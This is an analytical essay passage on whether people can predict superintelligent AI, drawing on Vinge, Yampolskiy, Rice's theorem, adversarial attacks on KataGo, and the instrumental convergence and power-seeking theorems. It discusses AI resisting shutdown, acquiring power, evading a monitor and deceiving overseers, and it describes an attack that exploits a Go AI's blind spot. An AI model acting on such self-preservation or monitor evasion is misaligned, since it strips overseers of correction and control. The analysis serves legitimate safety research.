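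Another commenter objected that the telephone is a poor comparison. A stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context for its decisions, whereas a language model's grasp of human values could be part of the same system that makes the decisions. This seems right, and it makes the understanding more useful than the comparison suggests. A more serious difficulty for Barnett, raised in a further comment in the thread, is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. If training tends to settle on whichever goal is simplest given what the system knows, then human values have to become easier to specify relative to the alternatives, which better understanding doesn't guarantee.

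The two sides also disagree about the AI systems that precede superintelligence. One participant told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and that the surprise was how early AI had come to understand them. Bensinger had conceded part of this in a remark that Barnett quotes, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett seems to be right on this point, because Bensinger's argument about timing assumed an early system that couldn't interpret its instructions, and developers now start with one that can.

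The question of motivation remains, and it is less settled than the slogan suggests. Another researcher in the discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. A model that helps its users has some disposition to help, whatever is going on inside it. Vojta Kovarik was willing to grant that current models do care about people's preferences. He worried that they might stop, or might also care about other things, once they became much more powerful and people relied on them for long, open-ended work. He said he would be more hopeful if users could no longer talk models out of their guardrails.

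This version of the worry is better than "it knows but doesn't care" because evidence can count for or against it. Good answers to moral questions are weak evidence that a system cares, since an indifferent system could give them too. Good conduct in unfamiliar situations where the system would gain by behaving badly is much stronger evidence. There is also some reason to think that understanding makes caring more likely. Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being moved by it, but thinks that acquiring such concepts early in training makes them more likely to shape its motives.

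### How well models predict people

The dispute takes for granted that AI systems can model people well. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which introduced a model called Centaur. They built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In others, they memorise letters or pick the odd one out of three objects.

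The extra training was light. The researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total, which took about five days to train on a single chip. They scored the model only on how well it predicted what participants did, so it got no reward for helping anyone win.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e<sup>−0.44</sup> is about 0.64), against 56 for Llama and 57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the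 specialised models in all but one of the experiments that compared them.

A model could do well on new participants just by having seen the same experiments before, so the researchers also changed the experiments:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
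| Slot-machine task with three options, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some tasks are harder to predict than others. Within each row, Centaur did best.

The gains over Llama are modest and concern small choices in laboratory tasks. Predicting which slot machine a volunteer will pick is very different from predicting how a town council will respond to a poisoned river. The participants also came disproportionately from rich Western countries, and Binz and colleagues say the dataset doesn't yet contain enough about how individuals differ.

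Critics have objected mostly to the claim that Centaur is a model of the human mind. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the cognitive scientist Peter Pirolli and his co-authors call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because predicting what people do doesn't explain how they think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that the scores may partly reflect peculiarities of the dataset. These are serious problems for a theory of psychology, but they matter less here because a system doesn't have to think like a person to anticipate one. If Centaur does predict people without thinking like them, that counts against the idea that predicting people requires a mind like theirs.

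Some of Centaur's predictions can be turned into explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly, the researchers found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

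A more damaging criticism is that Centaur may not understand the instructions people are given in the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that this limitation is fundamental. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions from its training to read "Please choose option A", which any cooperative human would do. Ding compares Centaur to a student who has over-prepared for an exam and learned tricks for guessing the answers. Nobody notices the tricks if the test questions contain the same statistical shortcuts as the practice questions.

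This objection matters for prediction, because a model that ignores the instructions will mispredict people whenever the instructions change what they do. Centaur's results on the magic carpets and the logic problems are some evidence that it learned more than shortcuts, though those experiments could share subtler patterns with the training data. But a weakness in one narrowly trained model is weak evidence of a limit on AI in general. An ordinary chatbot can choose option A when asked, and a superintelligence could too.

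### Who can predict whom

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which participants predicted how other players would behave in four economic games. Some of these players were human, and others were artificial agents with matching statistics. Centaur predicted the humans with 64 per cent accuracy but the artificial agents with only 35 per cent. The human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern. Skill at predicting people doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of minds, whether the predictor is a model or a person.

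A superintelligence might therefore predict people better than they predict it. It would have a written record, going back thousands of years, of how people think, argue, bargain and deceive one another. People would have a much shorter record of systems like it, and each new model might differ from the last. The indifferent plant manager could use this kind of knowledge to work out what the inspector will check and what will reassure the town, while a caring manager could use it to avoid hurting people by accident.

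People have one advantage in return, because developers can copy an AI system and put it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do to a town. These tests are most useful when the developers can guess which situations will matter and the system doesn't detect that it is being tested.

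## Predicting a smarter system's moves and predicting its results

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of predicting a smarter mind when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He sent an attempt at a similar story to the editor John Campbell, who rejected it. Vinge remembered the letter beginning, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital quotes his account in its article *Vingean uncertainty*.

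According to Vinge's Principle, nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do in a domain where the agent is smarter than they are. Fiction writers face the same limit. A writer can say that a character is a genius, and can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, but a writer who could work out exactly what a much smarter person would do in every scene would be that smart too. Anyone who builds an AI smarter than themselves therefore has to approve its design without knowing its future actions. Yudkowsky (2016) notes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers could do this because they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be good at it.

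The principle has an exception for very simple domains. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't play better or surprise her with a brilliant move.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's moves but fairly sure of its results. This seems odd at first, because the moves of a chess game determine who wins. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

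Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue, and before each of its turns she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If she has no idea which of 20 legal moves it will choose, she can give each one 5 per cent. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities, so if she gives a knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time. In any given position, she makes the same forecast for both opponents. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

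Suppose an observer who doesn't know a safe's four-digit code watches the owner dial it. She gives each digit a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, just as she would for a burglar dialling at random. But she is sure that the owner will open the safe, and she gives the burglar one chance in 10,000. Her forecasts of the digits leave out the most important thing she knows about the owner, which is that his digits will match the code.

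In the same way, Deep Blue's moves tend to be the good ones, whichever those are. In chess, though, the rules and the position settle which moves are good, with no secret code involved. The club player just can't work it all out. If she were able to, she could follow her own forecasts through every possible game and add up how often each side won. She would get the same answer for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue, realise that her forecasts described a much weaker player than Deep Blue, and change them. Since she can't, her belief that Deep Blue will win has to come from somewhere else, such as its record. If Anyone Builds It adds that even a top engine works out only some of the consequences of the rules, though more than its human opponent does.

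She should also draw different conclusions when each opponent surprises her. Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates has the best chance of winning. If it plays a rook sacrifice that she gave a 1 per cent probability, it rated the sacrifice above the move she expected, so she should mostly conclude that the sacrifice is better than she thought and that she is in trouble. If RandomBlue plays the same sacrifice, an unlikely move has come up by chance, and she should expect to win sooner.

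### The numbers

Chess ratings show how confident a forecast of the result can be. The Elo system turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If the stronger player is *D* points ahead, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

This gives 0.5 for equal players, 0.76 for a gap of 200 points, 0.91 for a gap of 400 and 0.99 for a gap of 800. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's human record at 2882. At his peak, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish, almost certainly from two draws. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

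Suppose a much weaker player tries to predict each of Stockfish's moves just before it plays, and is right half the time, which would be quite good. The chance of getting every move right in a 40-move game is (1/2)<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>. Even with 90 per cent accuracy per move, the chance would be only 1.5 per cent.

The difficulty of predicting a whole chess game doesn't show that anyone is playing well, because a game between two beginners would be just as hard to predict. Stockfish's result is predictable because the engine searches for another way to win if its opponent blocks one.

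### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's 2019 proof turns Vinge's Principle into a claim of impossibility. He argues that a person who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. This is convincing if the person has to make the predictions in her head, but much less so if she can use the system itself. A beginner with a chess engine on her phone can predict what an identical engine with the same fixed settings will play by running hers first. She can then play the same moves without becoming as good at chess as the engine, so making the same decisions as a system doesn't require being as smart as it is.

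A defender of the proof could answer that the predictor is the woman together with her phone, and that this pair does play as well as the engine. That seems fair, but the proof then covers only people who predict without such help, and the developers of a superintelligence would presumably have it running on their own computers. Yampolskiy cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that some complex programs do things that nobody can predict without running them. Even if that is true, developers could still make predictions by running the program.

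Running a copy of a system isn't always a useful way to predict what the system will do. A copy predicts the original only if it gets the same inputs, so the developers have to know what situation the original will face. The copy may also take as long to decide as the original does, which leaves no time to act on the warning. Giving a copy of a superintelligence internet access to find out what the original would do with it could be just as dangerous as giving the original access.

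Developers might instead read a system's decision from its internals before it acts. Many chess engines display the line of play they are calculating, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can often predict the engine's next move. A neural network has no built-in display of this kind, and how fully researchers can create one depends on how opaque the network is.

Predicting a choice can also be easier than making it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose a system has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Someone who doesn't know how to find them can still pick out the system's answer, 83 and 97, from a list of five pairs by multiplying each pair. This only helps if someone supplies the list and people can recognise a good answer. Yampolskiy quotes MIRI's worry that a superintelligence could win with strategies that people wouldn't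 understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. Similarly, a tenth-century engineer with the plans for a radio couldn't have told that it would work.

The proof has a further limit that doesn't depend on any tools. A person who can't predict every decision will get at least one wrong, but she might still be right about nearly all of them, including the ones that matter most. An employer can't foresee everything a brilliant accountant will do this year, but may have excellent grounds for thinking that she won't burn down the office. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), noting that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and doesn't exclude predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They write, "The question is, short of perfection, how much predictability is sufficient?"

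Yampolskiy quotes MIRI's observation that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it looks for solutions where people don't. So even a sound version of the proof wouldn't make an AI's surprising behaviour a sign that it is smarter than its observers.

### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it. Yampolskiy writes that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. This wording makes it sound as if each program were beyond prediction, but the theorem only rules out methods that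 work for every program.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI safety. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a perfect checker could read any program and determine whether it would ever do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does something harmful if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

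This argument doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. Apart from its copy of the checker, the program could be a few lines long. Even a superintelligence couldn't write a perfect checker for all programs. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems out of parts that developers have already proved safe, and making sure that the systems always stop. If a network always finishes its calculation and takes inputs of *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> of them, but not in practice, since 300 bits allow more inputs than there are particles in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. They admit that the main difficulty is specifying what counts as bad. An agent that runs a model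 in a loop might never stop, so they would also limit its number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works only for one fixed system at a time, and even then the checking may take impossibly long. If a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will still be safe. This is a problem for anyone who wants to permanently certify a system that keeps changing, but the limit again applies only to methods that must handle every case. Developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, though this would rule out many useful ones.

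It is therefore a mistake to infer directly from these theorems that AI will be unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes this mistake when it uses results by Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. Word processors are written in the same kinds of general-purpose languages to which Rice's theorem applies, yet people can usually predict that pressing K will type a K.

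### Rational players who can't predict each other

A result from game theory is more directly about predicting another mind. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young showed that perfectly rational players can play forever without learning to predict each other.

Foster and Young's example is the game of matching pennies. Every day Alice and Bob each put down a penny, heads or tails up. Alice wins if the pennies match and Bob wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, the solution is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Neither can predict the other's next penny, but each knows the odds. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides are up. Neither player knows how much the other likes each of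 these.

Suppose Bob has alternated between tails and heads for ten days and tails is next. If Alice predicts tails, she will play tails to match him. But if Bob is good at predicting Alice, he will foresee this and play heads, so her prediction fails. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the odds. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. If Bob thinks there is a 12.7 per cent chance that Alice will play heads, his tastes in snacks would have to make heads and tails equally valuable at exactly that probability. Tastes can vary continuously, so the probability of an exact balance is zero. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, for whom the proof is much harder.

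The players in this theorem are equally rational, so prediction fails because of the feedback between them. The theorem assumes that each can gain by outguessing the other, that they don't know each other's payoffs, and that they learn only from each other's past actions. Developers who can inspect an AI, or reset it and run it again, aren't in that position. The closest match would be an AI trying to evade a monitor that has time to check only some of its actions, because each side would want to outguess the other.

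Even then, the result can be much more predictable than the moves. Foster and Young's proof uses the fact that either player can toss a fair coin every day and expect to roughly break even, whatever the other does. They also point out that an outside observer may see regular patterns in how often each action occurs, even though the players can't predict each other from day to day. Similarly, if a monitor checks actions at random, we could forecast what share of the bad ones it will catch without knowing when they will happen.

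Changing the assumptions can also make prediction possible again. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) described a large class of idealised agents that can reason consistently about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended this work and proved that such agents eventually learn to predict each other in repeated games. The agents use a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When a question would lead to a contradiction, the oracle can answer at random. It can also make two options exactly equal in value, which they almost never are for Foster and Young's players.

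This is a theorem about ideal players who all share the same oracle, so it doesn't show that people could learn to predict a superintelligence. Leike and colleagues remark that an agent that learns by updating probabilities usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, which is close to Vinge's Principle. The oracle gets around this requirement, but in practice it can only be approximated.

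### When a forecast of the result fails

Despite these results, people can still forecast that Stockfish will beat Carlsen, but that forecast depends on knowing Stockfish's goal. If someone had secretly set the engine to lose, people would confidently forecast a win and be wrong. A superintelligence whose goal is unknown raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

The engine also has to be good enough to overcome whatever is in its way. In 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, but no engine can checkmate anyone with only a king. Outside chess, people can rule out some results because they know the laws of nature. For example, Yampolskiy quotes the claim that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

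Finally, the system mustn't have an unknown weakness that its surroundings can trigger. Stockfish misjudges some "fortresses", positions in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. It can rate a position as winning that a beginner can see is a draw. This hardly affects its results, because fortresses are rare and most opponents can't steer the game into one. A weakness matters much more if an opponent can find it and trigger it every time.

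This happened to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so making KataGo much stronger in ordinary play didn't remove the problem.

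The attacker was so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it easily. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect, and then captured the whole ring. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same trick.

A forecast based on Elo ratings would have been badly wrong here, because it would have given the attacker almost no chance. Elo ranks every player on a single scale, with KataGo far above professionals, professionals above amateurs, and amateurs above the attacker. KataGo's rating accurately described its results against opponents who played normal Go, and most of its opponents had been copies of itself.

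The attack also counts against the step in Yampolskiy's proof which says that anyone who can predict a system must be as smart as it is. While planning its moves, the attacker ran positions through KataGo's own network to estimate KataGo's replies. These predictions weren't perfect, but they were good enough for a player that loses to amateurs to beat a superhuman one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add positions from the attack to KataGo's practice games. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computing power that went into the defence, it won 92 per cent of the time. They also found a new trick in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones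 and loses the game.

Next they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against it. By the end it rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker still won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate search setting, with less than 5 per cent of its computing power. Finally, as another defence, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training through self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only meets opponents with its own blind spots gets little practice in correcting them.

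The defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, and some of the new attacks worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. But KataGo kept mishandling these rings even after seeing many examples, although it is far better at Go than any human and humans can easily learn to handle them. Opponents can exploit this blunder because it is repeatable, unlike an erratic mistake.

A forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goals should therefore allow for opponents who look for its weaknesses. But it would be reckless to rely on finding a weakness. The attackers could test a frozen copy of KataGo and lose any number of practice games. Developers might have similar advantages before they release a superintelligence, but people trying to stop one afterwards probably wouldn't.

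## Predicting a system whose goals are unfamiliar

People who forecast that Stockfish will win rely on knowing that it plays to win. If an AI had an alien goal, one that no human would hold or easily guess, forecasters might not know what it was trying to achieve. How much this would hurt their predictions depends on the method they use.

### Empathy and the intentional stance

Empathy, or imagining being someone else, lets people predict each other with much less reasoning. A woman who sees her neighbour locked out in the rain expects him to phone someone with a spare key. She dislikes being wet when she imagines herself in his place, so she doesn't have to work out that people dislike it.

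Someone who predicts an AI's behaviour by imagining herself in its place assumes human needs and habits without noticing, which causes errors when the AI's goal is alien. If she imagines being an AI that wants only to count grains of sand, she correctly pictures herself counting. Unless she is careful, she also pictures herself stopping for lunch, getting bored and apologising to people she disturbs. She can correct these mistakes only if she knows what the AI wants.

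The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of prediction that depends less on likeness. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent and works out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it wants, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. In one of Dennett's examples, the opponent of a chess computer can predict its move by asking which move would be best for it, ignoring the wiring and the program. The computer doesn't have to resemble a person or feel anything for this to work, but the opponent has to know its goal.

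Experiments on flour beetles show how the two methods can give different predictions. In the 1960s, some biologists believed that animals breed less when their group is in danger of outgrowing its food. If they were right, selecting for small groups might be expected to make animals breed less. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade kept many separate colonies of flour beetles, and every 37 days he started the next round from the colonies with the fewest adults. Within three or four rounds, these colonies were much smaller than others he had selected for large numbers, partly because the beetles were eating more of the colony's young.

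Someone who imagines being a beetle that has to keep numbers down will probably think of having fewer offspring, because most humans wouldn't consider eating them. Someone who reasons from Wade's criterion, which was only that few adults should be alive on day 37, would look for any way a colony could meet it, and eating the young is an obvious one. She still couldn't say how much cannibalism would contribute, and Wade also found changes in how many eggs the beetles laid and how fast they developed. The beetles had no goal of keeping the colony small, so she would really be predicting the selection process. She could do that because Wade had chosen the criterion and could tell her what it was.

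### Unknown goals and uncaring ones

A superintelligence with an alien goal would probably also be indifferent to people, so its indifference can be mistaken for the reason it is hard to predict. Suppose an AI controls the dam above a farming valley during a drought. The table shows what the residents could forecast in four cases.

| | The AI cares about the residents | The AI is indifferent to them |
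|---|---|---|
| They know its goal | It wants them to stay healthy, so it will supply kitchen taps before golf courses. | It wants to earn as much as possible from electricity, so it will hold water back until prices peak, even if crops die. |
| They don't know its goal | It might want them to be healthy, free or contented. They can't tell whether it will ration water or let them waste it. | It wants something they haven't guessed. It will probably try to keep control of the dam, but they can't tell what it will do with the water. |

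When the residents know the goal, they can predict the indifferent AI about as well as the caring one, as with the managers of the aluminium plant. When they don't know the goal, they can't predict either AI well. They usually can't tell whether the AI cares about them, so they have to make the same forecast in both cases, and indifference can't be the reason that forecast is poor.

If the residents somehow learned that the AI cared about them, they could rule out a few actions, such as flooding the valley for no reason, because they would know part of its goal. Whether the AI is indifferent matters much more for the consequences of a wrong forecast than for making one, since an AI that cares about the residents has a reason to limit the damage.

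An AI with alien goals is hard to predict mainly because nobody would think of those goals. If everybody knows that an AI wants paperclips, they can reason from that goal as easily as from a wish to win at chess. Conversely, a spy may want money and a quiet retirement, like her colleagues, but they can mispredict her for years because they are wrong about whom she works for.

### Bostrom's three routes

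Bostrom, who denies that a bizarre goal would make a superintelligence impossible to predict, describes three ways to approach the problem.

One way to predict such a system is to rely on the competence of its designers. If they can give it a goal of their choosing, and the goal stays the same, then anyone who knows the goal can predict that the system will pursue it. A forecaster might even make some predictions before the system exists, by asking who is likely to build it and what they will want. This method requires designers who can reliably instil a goal, which present training methods don't guarantee.

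Another way to predict a superintelligent AI is from motives it inherits from a human. If engineers digitally copied a particular person's brain, the copy might keep her motives even after they had made it far more intelligent, and her friends could use empathy to predict its behavior. The copy would have to be very accurate, and Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt the copy's values. Language models may inherit human traits more loosely, by learning from human writing.

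The third route, through convergent instrumental reasons, is the only one open to a forecaster who knows nothing about the system's goal or origins. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so she can expect the system to pursue them. She still needs to know something about its situation, and the system has to be intelligent enough to recognise what would help it. Bostrom thinks this method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are less likely to overlook instrumental reasons for acting. People usually assume the opposite, that intelligence makes an agent harder to predict.

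### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent feels. An article from IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, compares convergent goals to what Dennett called "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly all environments, so very different animals evolved it separately.

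Bostrom lists five such goals, beginning with self-preservation. An AI can't calculate digits of pi while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to protect its final goal, because a future version that wanted something else would stop calculating. Bostrom thinks protecting the final goal is more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself, because if one copy disappears, another with the same goal can carry on.

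The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. All of them would help with calculating pi, and it is hard to say when an agent would have enough. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep going if it had nothing better to do and the checks had no downside. An AI that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use resources from other star systems to build defences.

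He allows for exceptions to all five. An agent might change its final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, although the IEET article suggests that it would only pretend to change. Intelligence isn't worth having if it uses more resources than it helps the agent gain. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent among equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken the resources it could have used.

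An agent needs certain knowledge before it can have these instrumental goals. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of resisting an off switch. The AI would need to know that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if it is switched off. It would also need to be able to plan backwards from a goal to actions in different areas. A chess engine plans chess moves very well, but it has no information about the computer it runs on.

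Even if the thesis is true, a forecaster can use it to predict what an agent will try to get, but not how. Bostrom says that a superintelligence could pursue these goals in ways that wouldn't occur to people, perhaps by using physics that nobody has discovered. This resembles Vingean uncertainty, except that the forecaster doesn't know the final goal and can predict only some of the intermediate ones.

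### Three times in four

A small example shows how a forecaster could predict an agent's choice without knowing anything about its goal. Suppose an AI has to press one of two buttons. One shuts it down permanently. The other keeps it running and lets it choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C, to bring about. The AI cares only about which of the four results (shutdown, A, B or C) it ends up with, and its score for each is a random number between 0 and 1.

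The AI should choose shutdown only if shutdown has the highest score of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best the other three. The AI in this example is not assumed to value survival. If a running AI could choose among *n* outcomes, staying on would be best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is over 99.9 per cent when *n* is 1,000.

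The scores don't have to come from an even spread. Any four different scores, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four results in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest score in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three-quarters.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems based on this kind of shuffling. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

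Suppose one action leaves the agent with a copy of every option that another action would, plus some extra ones. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling any reward function's scores among the states. The proof pairs up the shuffles. In the example with the buttons, if a shuffle makes shutdown best, swapping the scores of shutdown and outcome A makes staying on best. Every shuffle that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at most half of the shuffles can favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown's score with B's or C's has the same effect, and these extra swaps raise the minimum share that favours staying on to three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, proved a lower bound of three-quarters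 for avoiding shutdown in a toy world from the original paper.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over all possible reward functions, the best reward an agent could get from its position, excluding what it gets just for being there. In the example, the position after shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score, and the running AI has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Turner and colleagues also show that, if the aim is to maximize long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man not to die immediately, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

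More power isn't always better, even by Turner and colleagues' own measure of power. They describe a small world in which the more powerful of two moves is best for only a third of random reward functions. They point out that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks aren't fully observable. So the theorems don't prove that a superintelligence will seek power, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise.

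### Useful things that nobody pursues

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and that such agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

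A modest penalty changes the result in the example with the buttons. Suppose staying on lowers the AI's final score by *c*. Staying on is then best with probability 3/4 − *c* + *c*<sup>4</sup>/4. If *c* is 0.25, this is almost exactly one half, so a forecaster could do little better than guess. The theorems about average reward over an unlimited future avoid this problem, because a one-off penalty has practically no effect on a long enough average.

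People sometimes reply that acquiring resources and technology would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection is fair if the forecaster knows nothing about those desires. It is less convincing when the resources would help the AI achieve its goal. For example, an AI that needs more computing power for its calculations could save time overall by first spending time to get it.

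Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, to find out what follows from complete ignorance of an agent's goals. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. The draw doesn't favour any outcome, so for every set of desires that makes one act better, an equally likely set makes the other better. Sia may care about the acts themselves as well as their outcomes. If she loves calculating pi, she might not want to interrupt it to seize more computers.

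Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. On a slightly stronger assumption about how her desires vary, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later, as in the example with the buttons. And in many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. She can change her desires and take the first prize, keep them and take the first, or keep them and take the second. If she is equally likely to prefer any of these three results, the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three.

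This supports one item on Bostrom's list, although philosophers disagree even about that. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

Gallow thinks the case for the rest of the list is weaker. Becoming more intelligent, for instance, may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what a more intelligent version of herself will choose. A bias towards having more choices doesn't necessarily favour survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with randomly chosen goals is more likely to play. The game is contrived, but it shows that a forecaster has to look at the actual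 decision and can't assume that an agent with unknown goals will protect itself.

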